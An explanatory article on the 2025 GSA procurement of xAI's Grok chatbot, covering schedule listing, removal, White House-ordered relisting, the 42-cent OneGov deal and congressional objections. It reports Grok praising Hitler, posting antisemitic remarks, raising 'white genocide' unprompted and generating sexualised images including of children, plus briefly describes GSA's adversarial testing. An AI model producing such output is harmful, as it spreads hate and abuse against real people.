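# Grok and the US General Services Administration: how a federal AI deal was dropped and then signed in 2025

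## How does GSA buy AI for the government, and what had Grok done by July 2025?

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other US federal agencies can buy from, and in 2025 it began making government-wide deals for AI chatbots. Elon Musk's company xAI makes one of them, Grok, which answers users on his social network X. On 14 July 2025, days after Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X, xAI announced that GSA had added it to the government's standing catalogue of contracts, according to Mathews's *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (2025). By mid-August, Grok's federal listing had disappeared from the website of the reseller Carahsoft, and GSA had opened a new AI platform without Grok, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. In late August, Josh Gruenbaum, who headed GSA's contracting arm, the Federal Acquisition Service,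 emailed staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH" (White House). Wired obtained the email, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes it. On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced an agreement with xAI that priced Grok at 42 cents per agency. On 25 November 2026, GSA's web page for federal AI buyers, *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still listed Grok at that price.

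### From the vendor to the federal user

A civil servant can use a chatbot from a company like xAI only after at least five separate decisions. Different people make these decisions, not necessarily in a fixed order, and most have little to do with how the chatbot behaves.

The catalogue is the Multiple Award Schedule (the schedule), a set of long-term contracts from which any agency may order. Grok reached it through Carahsoft, which sells other firms' technology to the government and already held a schedule contract. Adding a product to an existing contract requires only a modification, which a GSA contracting officer approves or rejects. The application checklist in GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule (MAS) Modification Guide* (2025) includes the maker's licence terms, a price list, product literature, evidence that the price is fair and a statement that the product complies with trade rules.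 The reseller must also state that the product is not essentially the same as a lower-priced one that has been removed from the schedule. A reseller taking on a new manufacturer normally adds a letter of supply, unless the manufacturer takes part in a GSA verification scheme. The contracting officer may ask for more, but no item on the checklist concerns how a product has behaved in use.

FedScoop found an xAI service agreement on Carahsoft's website in a file marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". The agreement included the kind of changes that companies make for government customers. If the label gives the date of GSA's approval, the agency had cleared the terms for Grok before the July posts.

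GSA also negotiates prices directly with technology makers for the whole government, under a programme called OneGov that it launched on 29 April 2025. It promised standard terms, more transparent prices and better cybersecurity. It presented direct dealing as a change from buying software through resellers, though it still directs agencies that want Grok to a reseller. Outsiders could not easily tell what else GSA weighs when it picks a partner. Federal News Network's *What's missing from GSA's OneGov strategy* (2025) pointed out that May that the agency had publicised the strategy without releasing it. A OneGov price mainly changes agencies' incentive to buy. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were each offering their models to agencies for a dollar, and FedScoop's sources thought such deals were meant to push agencies to authorise the products more quickly.

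USAi is a platform where federal staff can try AI models from several companies. It opened on 14 August 2025. GSA called it an evaluation suite and did not charge agencies to use it. According to U.S. Digital Corps' *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*, it began as a six-month trial under memorandums of understanding with participating agencies. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) compared it to a test drive before a purchase.

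Testing is the one step under GSA's control where staff examine a model's outputs. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the process to FedScoop for *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. A safety team tests each "family" of models for performance, resistance to attack and harms such as hate speech. A safety board then uses the results to judge whether the family meets its standards. The team doesn't need a contract with the model's maker because GSA already rents models through large cloud companies, and Grok 3 was available on Microsoft's cloud. Whitman stressed that studying Grok was "measurement" and that GSA had not put Grok into operation.

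An agency can also order a listed product that USAi does not carry. Grok was one such product when GSA announced the September agreement, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

FedRAMP, the fourth step, is a federal programme dating from 2011 that checks the security of cloud services. It assesses how well a service protects the government's data, so a chatbot that produces slurs from a well-secured server is not, as such, a FedRAMP problem. GSA tells agencies that a cloud provider must hold a FedRAMP authorisation or be "in the process of obtaining" one. The programme opened a priority track for chatbots meant for routine use by federal workers. At the end of 2025, GSA expected the first three authorisations on that track in January 2026, so no company had come through it by the summer of 2025.

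Finally, officials at the agency that would use the product decide whether to order it, and the agency's security staff decide whether to grant an "authority to operate", the formal permission to run a system on the agency's network. GSA advises agencies to start from a defined need, try the tool with a small group, find out where the data goes, and involve their chief information, AI, data, security and privacy officers. A listing on the schedule makes an order easy to place but does not commit any agency to buy or authorize the product.

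### The rules under which a record could count

In mid-2025, three sets of rules gave officials some basis for considering a vendor's conduct record. This record is what is known about how the company and its product have behaved, as distinct from price, capability and data security.

The oldest is the responsibility test in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchasing. A contracting officer may award a contract only after finding the prospective contractor "responsible", and *9.104-1 General standards* lists seven conditions for this. Most concern capacity, such as money, equipment and the ability to deliver on time. Two concern the firm's past, requiring a satisfactory performance record and a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. The Congressional Research Service's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation*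 explains that officials judge responsibility by looking at the firm itself, whereas price and qualifications concern its particular offer.

The contractor for Grok was the reseller Carahsoft. The regulation's text does not settle whether the test also applies to xAI, the manufacturer, and much depends on whether xAI was a subcontractor. *9.104-4 Subcontractor responsibility* generally leaves the main contractor to judge its own subcontractors. The government's contracting officer may judge a subcontractor directly when that is in the government's interest, for instance where the contract involves "substantial subcontracting", but must then apply the same standards as for a main contractor.

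Part 9 of the regulation, which contains the responsibility test, does not define "subcontractor", as the law firm Schwabe's comparison of the old and new wording shows (*Part 9*, 2025). Part 44, which deals with subcontracting, has a definition that covers "any supplier, distributor, vendor, or firm" that furnishes supplies or services to a main contractor (Schwabe, *Part 44*, 2025). xAI plausibly fits that definition, and a resale in which another company makes the entire product might well count as substantial subcontracting. But the definition belongs to a different part of the regulation, and an official could answer that a company whose finished product is merely resold is not performing any of the reseller's contract. Both readings are plausible, but even the one that includes xAI permits GSA to examine the company without requiring it to.

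Timing is also a difficulty, because the test of whether a contractor is responsible applies before award. In *Advanced Technology Systems, Inc* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on disputes over federal contracts, considered an order that the housing department had placed under a schedule contract. A losing bidder argued that the winner's steep discounts should have made the department check again whether the firm was responsible. GAO disagreed, because the test covers only "prospective" contractors and GSA's finding when it awards the schedule contract covers every later order. Ordering agencies may repeat the test but need not. GAO also relied on an earlier ruling that even extending a contract through an option requires no new finding.

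Grok was a new manufacturer's product added to an existing contract, a situation the decision did not address. By the same reasoning, though, the modification probably did not trigger a new test, because Carahsoft had already passed it.

If an officer had examined xAI anyway, the performance standard would have decided little, because xAI was two years old and the regulation forbids finding a firm responsible or not solely because it lacks a relevant history. The integrity standard is an awkward fit for a chatbot's posts. The government database that officers must consult for it holds records such as criminal and civil proceedings connected with public contracts, and terminations for default. But under the older wording that Schwabe reproduces, officers "should" also use other sources, such as publications, so they could have considered press coverage of Grok. Perhaps the closest fit is the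 standard on organisation and controls. It covers, where appropriate, the quality assurance and safety programmes of the contractor "and subcontractors", which would seem to include how xAI tests its software before release.

Officers could also write special standards for a whole class of purchases, which might have included chatbots. GSA later dropped that provision from its rewritten Part 9, but *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9* (Koses, 2025) set 3 November 2025 as the date for the change, so the older text applied throughout that summer.

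The second set of rules comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies buy and use AI. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on acquiring it. GSA cites both as support for faster adoption, but Public Citizen (2025), an advocacy group, wrote to OMB that Grok was incompatible with them. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen later set out the legal argument in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*. Branch argues that agencies must assess an AI system's risks before deployment, document how they reduce them and keep evaluating afterwards, and that they may suspend a system whose risks they cannot adequately reduce.

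That is an advocate's reading, and Branch's essay does not indicate that any court has endorsed it in Grok's case. Even on this reading, the agency that deploys the product does most of the work, at the last of the five steps. A GSA contracting officer handling a reseller's price list acts at an earlier step.

The third is executive order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025, about two weeks after Grok's posts. It is the only one of the three specifically about what a language model outputs. It allows agencies to buy only models developed in line with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A chatbot that praises Hitler would probably violate both. But the order had no contractual force that summer. *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) explains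 that OMB had until 20 November 2025 to issue guidance. Only then would agencies have to write the principles into their new and existing contracts and make vendors liable for the cost of removing a model that violated them.

### What Grok posted, and how xAI explained it

In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had not asked about it, according to PolitiFact. In early July, it began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks on X. It called itself "MechaHitler" and made conspiratorial comments about people with Jewish surnames. Technology Magazine's *Revealed* quotes other posts, including "Heil Hitler", a claim that Jews control Hollywood and a suggestion that Jewish people be sent "back home to Saturn". xAI took the chatbot offline for a time.

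Accounts of the cause are consistent but differ in emphasis. Observers found an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims in Grok's system prompt, the standing text an operator places before every conversation. According to FedScoop, xAI had apparently added the line before the posts and later removed it. *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract*, in The Independent, reports that the trouble followed an update intended to make Grok less "woke".

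xAI apologised and blamed an update to a code path. A fuller form of the explanation appears in Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, an aggregator's summary and so weaker evidence. There, xAI told lawmakers that an unintended "upstream" change had reactivated old instructions which made Grok give priority to the user's tone, and that it had since removed the code and tightened its testing before release. Musk, for his part, conceded that Grok could be "too compliant to user prompts", in words that Branch quotes.

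Both accounts can be true, since the reactivated instructions may have included the line that observers found. They differ on how far the company had intended what it switched on. Either way, if the fault lay in instructions added on top of the model, the same model might behave quite differently under a government agency's own instructions, for better or worse. Whitman's plan for testing Grok allowed for this. His team would run it without a system prompt, then with one, and then with a "negative" one, to attack it "from as many angles as possible", he told FedScoop.

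## Why was Grok left out of the August 2025 deals?

GSA was pursuing xAI a month before Grok's posts. One source confirmed to FedScoop that agency employees met xAI representatives, without Musk, on 4 June 2025. The fullest account of the dealings is Wired's 14 August report, based on emails and unnamed people involved. According to The Independent's summary of that report, the meeting lasted two hours and was held "to see what opportunities may exist for automation and streamlining". It went well, and GSA pressed on, hoping to build Grok into its internal systems. Because Wired had emails and FedScoop had its own source, there is little doubt that the meeting took place.

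There is weaker evidence about what GSA's leaders wanted and what their staff thought of it. One employee told Wired, "We kept saying, 'Are you sure?'" and said the reply was "No, we gotta have Grok". This is one person's memory, and it doesn't explain what worried the staff. They may have been concerned that Grok had brought up "white genocide" unprompted in May, but they may just as well have doubted the technology, or the wisdom of buying from Musk, who was leaving the administration that month.

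Grok was probably on the schedule by the end of June. The Carahsoft file marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25" has a data processing addendum that names the schedule, which ties the approval to that contract rather than another sale.

Other GSA employees were getting ready to test the model. On 10 July, in the week of the posts, FedScoop's *Grok for gov?* described a page on the code-sharing site GitHub where they were discussing how to add Grok 3 to a test environment. In an entry from 8 July, someone who appeared to work for GSA was trying unsuccessfully to access Grok 3. Two people told FedScoop that Grok had recently been approved for GSAi, the chatbot platform GSA had built for federal workers. A spokesperson said that GSA welcomed all American companies and models "who abide by our terms and conditions". The GitHub page disappeared from public view after the article came out.

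The leadership stayed interested in Grok at first, despite the posts. The same employee told Wired that "the week after Grok went MechaHitler", leaders were asking "Where are we on Grok?" and the staff's reaction was "Do you not read a newspaper?" On 14 July, xAI (2025) announced that its products were on the schedule and said this made them available to "every federal government department, agency, or office". Within days of the posts, the Pentagon also went ahead with a contract worth up to $200 million.

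The plan collapsed when the deal was about to become public. GSA staff "were told to remove Grok" from the agency's offering, according to Futurism's summary of Wired's report. None of the accounts names the person whose instruction they carried out. FedScoop describes Wired's evidence for the collapse as "sources with knowledge of the discussions", so the evidence for this step is testimony, whereas the June meeting is documented in emails and the listing in a contract document.

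The accounts also don't say when the instruction was given. It presumably came between the week of 14 July, when leaders were still asking about Grok, and mid-August, when FedScoop found that the federal listing was gone. GSA's leadership changed in that period. Stephen Ehikian, who had been acting administrator since before the summer's talks ended, stepped back to deputy in the week of 21 July, and Michael Rigas was acting administrator by 5 August. No source connects the change with Grok, but the leaders who wanted Grok in June may not have been the people who had it removed.

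### A missing discount and a vanished listing

xAI lost two things that summer, and press accounts often run them together. One was a OneGov deal that it never got. The other was a place on the schedule that it already had.

On 5 August, GSA said it had added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the schedule. The OneGov prices followed separately. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA's To-Do List by December* (2025), OpenAI agreed to a price of $1 on 6 August, Anthropic agreed to the same price on 12 August, and Google agreed to 47 cents on 21 August. xAI was apparently meant to have a similar deal.

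According to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, the business version of ChatGPT cost $191 per user per year on the schedule alone, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Under OneGov, the same agency would pay $1 for all its users. A company on the schedule without a OneGov price could still sell to the government, but agencies would have had to pay it full price while its rivals charged almost nothing.

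Losing the schedule listing was more serious, because it closed the usual route for agencies to order Grok. An agency with its own Microsoft cloud contract might still have been able to use Grok 3 that way, as GSA did for its tests. FedScoop compared Carahsoft's page for xAI with an archived copy and found that the older version listed xAI's products for sale to federal agencies through GSA, while the new one offered them only to state and local governments and no longer mentioned xAI's federal procurement contract. Carahsoft was evidently still willing to sell Grok, so the change was specific to federal customers.

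In late August, Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's contracting arm, wrote in an email that he wanted Grok "back" and asked for all the products "we had previously (3 & 4)", according to Engadget. He therefore believed that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had been on the schedule and had come off it. This makes it unlikely that Grok was missing from Carahsoft's web page because of a mistake or a revision in progress, which would have been plausible without the email because the page is a reseller's and not GSA's contract file. Neither Carahsoft nor xAI gave FedScoop a comment.

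One instruction may have caused both losses, but the published accounts do not establish this. Futurism's phrase "remove Grok from the contract offering" could mean taking an existing product off Carahsoft's contract, or cutting xAI out of a package that GSA was about to announce. The word "remove" suits the first meaning, but the instruction came just before the announcement, which suits the second.

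In a statement to FedScoop responding to the reports, GSA said that it was evaluating a broad range of models under protocols that put data security and accuracy first, that it treated every company equally, and that the pace of approvals depended partly on how ready each provider was. It added that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". GSA neither confirmed nor denied that it had dropped a deal with xAI. It discussed only absent models, and its explanation fits a company still waiting for its first approval better than one that had been on the schedule since June.

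### Was it the testing, the quarrel or the posts?

GSA said that its review of models was still under way, and part of the record supports this explanation. In early August Whitman told FedScoop that his team could go to the safety board "once we evaluate Grok 3 and 4 together", so the board had not yet ruled on either model. CDO Magazine's *US Adds OpenAI, Google, Anthropic to Approved Federal AI Vendor List* (2025) reported that GSA officials said they had vetted the other three companies' models for performance and security. Jain's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Win US Approval For AI Adoption* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report in which GSA said these companies were further ahead in the process. The article also quoted Ehikian, who insisted that the agency was not "picking winners or losers".

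Unfinished testing is a good explanation for Grok's absence from USAi, which launched with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. FedScoop reported that GSA was adding models to the platform only after safety tests, and that Grok was still under review days after the launch.

The lack of test results explains the lost listing much less well. GSA had apparently approved Grok's terms on 26 June, and on 8 July its staff were still struggling to open Grok 3 for testing. If the agency could list an untested model in June, the lack of test results alone was no reason to remove it. The same is true of the OneGov deal, if Wired is right that GSA was about to announce it.

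The explanation could hold if GSA decided during July to stop listing untested models, but GSA did not claim to have adopted such a rule, and its checklist for schedule modifications includes no test of this kind. Whitman described the safety team as new and the testing method as recently developed, so the policy may have changed that month. Such a change would explain why Grok came off while three tested rivals went on.

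The testing was partly about the posts. A GSA official later told FedScoop that the safety team had tried to reproduce the problems reported with Grok and find their root cause. Staff had begun looking at Grok 3 before the scandal, so the posts did not start the review, but they gave the testers more to investigate. Unfinished testing and the posts may both explain why Grok was left out, though the testing would have been much easier for a spokesperson to cite.

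The timing makes the quarrel between Trump and Musk an unlikely explanation. The two men fell out publicly in early June, around the time of the first meeting. GSA officials had good reason then to avoid Musk for the president's sake, but they stayed enthusiastic about Grok through the worst of the quarrel. When xAI announced its listing in July, Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies* noted that this came despite Trump's threat to cut off subsidies to Musk's companies.

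An exchange on 23 July supports this theory better. A reporter asked Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, whether Trump would support agencies contracting with xAI. "I don't think so, no", she answered, according to NOTUS's *Trump Denies Speculation He May Cancel Contracts With Elon Musk's AI Company*, and she said she would ask him about cancelling existing contracts. Her answer came within the period when the instruction to remove Grok was probably given, and a GSA official could easily have taken it as a signal.

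But on 24 July, a day after Leavitt's remark, Trump wrote that he wanted Musk's companies to "THRIVE" and denied that he would take away their subsidies. He did not mention xAI or its contracts, so a cautious official might still have hesitated. Still, blaming the quarrel means assuming that someone acted on Leavitt's remark either within hours or after Trump had publicly contradicted it. None of the accounts reports a White House order to drop Grok, and the only reported White House instruction, in late August, was to put it back.

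The remaining explanation is the posts, which two people told Wired they believed were the reason. The Independent calls them "company employees", which suggests they worked for xAI, but they seem more likely to have been GSA staff, since Futurism mentions them straight after quoting a worker who complained about GSA's leaders. GSA staff could have seen the deal fall apart up close without knowing why. Futurism adds that the official reason is unclear, so their explanation was an informed guess.

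Grok praised Hitler in early July, but GSA's leaders were still eager about Grok in the week of 14 July, when xAI advertised its listing. If the posts themselves had appalled them, they would presumably have acted sooner.

In the following weeks, Democrats in Congress protested against the Pentagon contract, and on 25 July two of them, Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch, wrote to GSA itself, as FedScoop reported in *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok's use in government*. They objected to fast-tracking a product with a "demonstrably inaccurate and offensive bias" that would also enrich Musk. They asked for GSA's communications with xAI, the full history of the vanished GitHub page, and the names and financial disclosures of everyone at GSA involved in evaluating xAI's models. By then the president had signed his order against "woke" AI. When GSA announced the first three companies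 on 5 August, Gruenbaum said it was looking for models that put truthfulness and "freedom from ideological bias" first. Introducing Grok in those terms would have been awkward a month after the "MechaHitler" episode.

On this reading, the posts mattered mainly because a public announcement would have drawn attention to them. This explains the delay and the last-minute timing better than the other two theories do, but it is still an inference. If it is right, Grok's conduct record counted only after GSA had approved the product for sale, and outside the formal checks. The accounts describe an instruction to staff, and none mentions a failed safety test or a finding that xAI was not a responsible contractor.

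## How did Grok return, and on what terms?

In late August, Josh Gruenbaum emailed GSA staff telling them to relist Grok "ASAP per the WH". He asked for someone to "get with Carahsoft on this immediately", and the reseller's contract changed the following week to include xAI again, according to Engadget. On the morning of Friday 29 August, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were for sale on GSA Advantage, the agency's online store for federal buyers.

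The evidence for Grok's return is better than the evidence for its removal, because Gruenbaum, the official in charge, put the instruction in writing and the contract then changed as he had asked. He told his staff by email that the White House wanted Grok back, but the email doesn't show what the White House had told him. "Per the WH" could refer to an order from the president, a call from an aide, or a conversation in which someone only asked why Grok was missing. The lines Engadget quotes don't name anyone at the White House, give a reason, or mention test results or any change at xAI.

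Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, reports that Trump and Musk shook hands at a memorial service on 21 September, about a month after the email. It was the first time anyone had seen them talking since their split. This timing counts against the obvious guess that a reconciliation was the motive, but they may have made up in private earlier, and Trump had already wished Musk's companies well in July.

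Another possible explanation is that the White House wanted every large American developer on the list. In its AI Action Plan, it pressed agencies to adopt AI, and in September GSA called Grok the "final frontier model" to join its offerings. An official could have wanted a complete list without favoring Musk. No document or named witness supports either explanation. GSA had said earlier in August that it treated all companies equally, which is hard to reconcile with a White House request for one of them unless the White House had asked for the others too.

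### What 42 cents bought

On 25 September xAI got the kind of discounted deal it had missed in August. The agreement gives each agency access to Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, a version that is cheaper to run, for 42 cents until March 2027. xAI also promised introductory training, engineers to help agencies install the models and, over time, more tailored support.

Carahsoft's *Grok Enterprise Offer to US Federal Government*, a one-page guide for buyers, gives more detail on the terms. A single order covers an unlimited number of users at an agency or department. Agencies must buy through Carahsoft's schedule contract. The offer runs from 17 September 2025, eight days before GSA announced it, to 14 March 2027.

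The agreement also includes an "upgrade path" to subscriptions that have more features, higher usage limits, and security aligned with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's security levels. GSA did not give a price for these subscriptions, but they presumably cost much more than the basic offer's 42 cents. For the basic offer, Carahsoft advertises SOC 2 Type 2 compliance, a private-sector security audit that does not replace the federal one. Agencies that had sensitive data or used Grok heavily would soon have a reason to upgrade. By September 2026, Grok for Government had the Pentagon's Impact Level 5 accreditation, which covers controlled but unclassified information, according to Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

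Spread over 18 months, 42 cents comes to 28 cents a year, against $1 a year for ChatGPT or Claude. That rate holds only for an agency that ordered at the start, if the end date in Carahsoft's guide is fixed. An agency that ordered in mid-March 2026 would have had 12 months of use left and so would have paid 42 cents for a year. (The guide also describes the subscription as lasting at least 18 months, so a late buyer might have argued for more time.)

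Musk picked 42 as a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Roytburg cites, so the figure had nothing to do with xAI's costs. Carahsoft's list price is $360 per user per year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $540,000 for 18 months. The guide calls the offer a 99% discount, but the actual discount is much larger. At 99% off, one user would still cost $3.60 a year, about 13 times what a whole agency pays a year under the deal.

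GSA advertised the agreement as its lowest price and longest term for AI under OneGov, but three days earlier it had announced that agencies could use Meta's Llama models for free.

### Competition and dependence

Grok is 72 cents a year cheaper than ChatGPT, too small a difference for any agency to choose it on price. At these prices an agency can order several chatbots and let its staff compare them. That is roughly what Gruenbaum had in mind when he told the Journal that he liked "strong competition and market tension" between the models. On that view, adding Grok gives federal workers another option and the other companies a reason to improve. The companies competed on price at first. FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* observed that prices seemed to fall with each new deal.

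But a near-zero price also removes one of the usual reasons to ask whether a product is worth having. An official who wants to spend half a million dollars on a chatbot has to defend the choice, and somebody will probably bring up the chatbot's history. At 42 cents, that discussion happens only if someone decides to start it.

The competition is also limited to companies that can afford to give their products away. Ask Sage, a small firm that sells AI tools through Carahsoft's schedule contract, protested to GAO about the $1 price for Claude. It argued that unlimited licences at that price were out of line with commercial practice and risked locking agencies in. GAO dismissed the protest in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) without deciding whether this was true. GSA had added Claude and cut its price in separate modifications to Carahsoft's contract, and GAO generally does not review changes to a contract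 already awarded. It makes an exception for changes beyond the contract's original scope, but Ask Sage could not use the exception because it was Carahsoft's supplier and had not bid for the contract itself.

Grok came back through a modification of Carahsoft's schedule contract too. A rival selling through Carahsoft would probably have got the same answer if it had objected to Grok's relisting or price, so the most familiar way to challenge a federal purchase was of little use here.

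GSA officials knew that agencies could come to depend on a discounted tool and then be unable to afford it when the discount ended. On 16 September, the day before the Grok terms began, Kyra Stewart, acting director of GSA's office for managing technology vendors, said the agency did not want to see this "OEM creep" (an OEM is the original maker of a product). According to MeriTalk, GSA was responding by extending short agreements and getting some companies to commit to talks before the end of the term. When the Grok agreement was announced, MeriTalk connected the deal's 18-month term with this policy.

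A longer term gives an agency more time to budget for the real price, but it also gives staff more time to build their work around the product, which may deepen the dependence the longer term is meant to soften. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks habit is the main danger. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (August 2026), she argues that agencies will pay for "unwinding months of institutional dependency" if they switch, and that most people would rather stay where they are. She adds that federal purchasing rules warn against below-cost entry prices for this reason. Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, is less worried. She told FedScoop that an agency would have to pay for integration and maintenance even if it bought licences at full price. That is a fair answer to the complaint about hidden costs, but an agency could still face a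 much higher price at renewal.

One-dollar chatbot deals were already ending by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI began charging agencies by consumption under a deal that runs through 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic's new terms gave agencies 40% off usage, which is billed by the token, a small unit of text (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its deal again when its 47-cent offer ran out in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

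Grok's current price ends on 14 March 2027, and Carahsoft's guide does not list a renewal price. If xAI returned to its list price, the bill for an agency with 1,000 users would rise from pennies to $360,000 a year, though a large customer would expect to negotiate a lower price.

### The objections

Before Grok returned, more than a dozen lawmakers from both parties, led by the Democrat Jacky Rosen and the Republican James Lankford, wrote to Musk on 22 July and called xAI's failure to prevent hate speech "reckless, unacceptable, and antisemitic", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). They mostly asked how xAI tests its software (Rosen and Lankford, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). They wanted to know whether the update of 4 July had gone through a different process from usual, whether tests before that update and an earlier one in May had shown any sign of antisemitism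 and, if so, why xAI had released the updates.

Rosen said in September that xAI had answered none of these questions. The company had given lawmakers some explanation that summer, blaming an "upstream" change, so Rosen may have meant that it ignored this particular letter.

On 28 August more than 30 advocacy groups, led by Public Citizen (2025), wrote to Russell Vought, the director of OMB, asking him to bar Grok from federal use. By then Carahsoft's contract had probably changed. Besides "MechaHitler", the groups' list of incidents included doubts about the Holocaust's death toll, climate denial and sexual images of people who had not consented. They complained that xAI had released no safety testing for Grok, and that no agency had published the kind of evaluation they believed OMB's memoranda required. They also held that the government should trust no language model until Congress had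 passed strong regulation, an objection that no test of Grok could have met.

Two weeks later, on 10 September, senators questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about Grok. The Senate Commerce Committee published the official record of the hearing as *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Gary Peters asked why the administration had not followed its own standards when it bought Grok. Kratsios replied that the president's order against "woke" AI called for models that were truth-seeking and accurate. Rosen raised Grok's antisemitic posts and the reported White House pressure on GSA, and asked Kratsios to commit to keeping such AI out of agencies. He promised to carry out the order and, when pressed, said that her examples "obviously aren't true seeking and accurate". He did not address the reported pressure.

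Opponents of Grok interpreted the answer in opposite ways. The Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit* treats it as an evasion. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), the groups' second letter to OMB, treats it as an official admission that Grok's outputs violated the order.

Kratsios conceded less than the groups claim. He agreed that certain outputs, including praise for Hitler, were of the kind the order was meant to prevent, but he did not say that Grok as a product failed the standard. Edward Markey came closer to getting him to say so. He read out a post in which Grok claimed that xAI had tried to train it "to appeal to the right", and asked whether xAI should be disqualified from federal contracts. A chatbot's remarks about its own training are weak evidence of how the company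 trained it. Kratsios began his reply with "Yes", but then said only that models would face restrictions if they fell short of the standard, which forthcoming guidance would define. The Grok terms took effect a week after the hearing, when that guidance had still not been written.

### Did GSA's tests answer them?

On the day of the announcement, a GSA official whom FedScoop did not name replied that the agency's AI safety team had analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from data scientists in the chief data officer's office. The team had tried to reproduce the July failures and find their cause, and had tested for systematic bias. It gave its results to the chief data officer's office, which decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. The official said GSA was still monitoring the models and running safety benchmarks.

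This is the clearest sign in the 2025 record that GSA looked at what Grok had done before promoting it. But the official did not say whether the team had reproduced the July failures or found their cause, or what Grok 4 had to do to pass. The decision to clear Grok 4 would be reassuring if the testers had tried hard and got nothing offensive out of it. But it is also consistent with their getting slurs only under hostile instructions and judging this tolerable, in which case agencies would want to know which instructions.

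The tests probably did not decide whether Grok went back on sale. The review was still going on in mid-August, and Gruenbaum's email came soon afterwards. The team could have finished in between, but only by working quickly. Even then, the relisting included Grok 3, and the official reported a favourable decision only on Grok 4, so at least one model seems to have gone back on the schedule without clearance. The tests may have mattered more in September, when GSA left Grok 3 out of the OneGov deal, although xAI may simply have preferred to offer its newer models. The deal also included Grok 4 Fast, which the official did not mention. GSA approves models by "family", so it may have considered the clearance of Grok 4 enough.

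Tests of this kind also leave the senators' questions to xAI unanswered. xAI said that mistakenly reactivated instructions caused the July posts. If so, a model that behaves well in GSA's test environment in September could still behave badly after another such mistake. Whether that happens depends on how xAI checks its updates. GSA's continued monitoring might catch a bad update, but only after xAI had made it.

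Publishing the results would have let outsiders judge some of this. At the end of October, the advocacy groups were still asking OMB to make any safety tests public and to suspend Grok until it had completed a full review. Branch (2025), in *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI*, made the same demand and called for a hearing in Congress. Published results might not have settled the argument, because the science was still developing. At the September hearing, Kratsios himself told senators that the ability to work out how to evaluate AI models "is still not complete".

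## Did Grok's record matter after the deal was signed?

GSA's data office had cleared Grok 4 by the time the agency announced the 42-cent deal. But GSA did not put the model on USAi, which already offered models from Grok's main rivals, as FedScoop noted. Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*, published after the deal, attributed this to ongoing internal safety testing.

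It is odd for an agency to clear a model while still testing it. The most likely explanation is that GSA applied a higher standard to USAi than to the schedule. When Carahsoft sells Grok to an agency, that agency decides whether and how to run it. On USAi, GSA serves the model to other agencies' staff and would be responsible for its output.

Senator Gary Peters questioned Edward Forst, the nominee to head GSA, about Grok at Forst's confirmation hearing on 23 October 2025. Peters recalled that Forst had told him privately that GSA's approval signals acceptance across the government, and asked what signal the purchase of Grok sent. Forst replied that, if Peters had described the product correctly, it was not "the signal we would necessarily want to send", according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Nominations of Edward Forst, Charles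 Arrington, John Cuong Truong* (2025). Peters then asked him to pause the use of Grok until senators had documents on the purchase, including any that showed whether GSA had done a comprehensive risk assessment.

Forst promised to meet the team, learn how it had selected Grok and "rectify" any gaps in the process, but he did not agree to a pause. GSA could keep that promise by completing its paperwork, regardless of what Grok had posted. Forst was running the agency by the end of February 2026.

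Grok's record got worse in the meantime. At the start of 2026 it flooded X with sexualised images. Researchers estimated that it made more than three million within days, including over 23,000 of children, according to figures Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted in a letter to the defence secretary (Warren (2026)). Musk announced in January that only paying customers would be able to use the image tools. *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch (2026)) reports that state attorneys general and allied governments opened investigations, and that French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February.

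The images came from the public version of Grok, not the one agencies buy, but xAI is responsible for the safeguards on both. In early February, more than 30 organisations signed a third letter asking OMB to bar Grok, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*.

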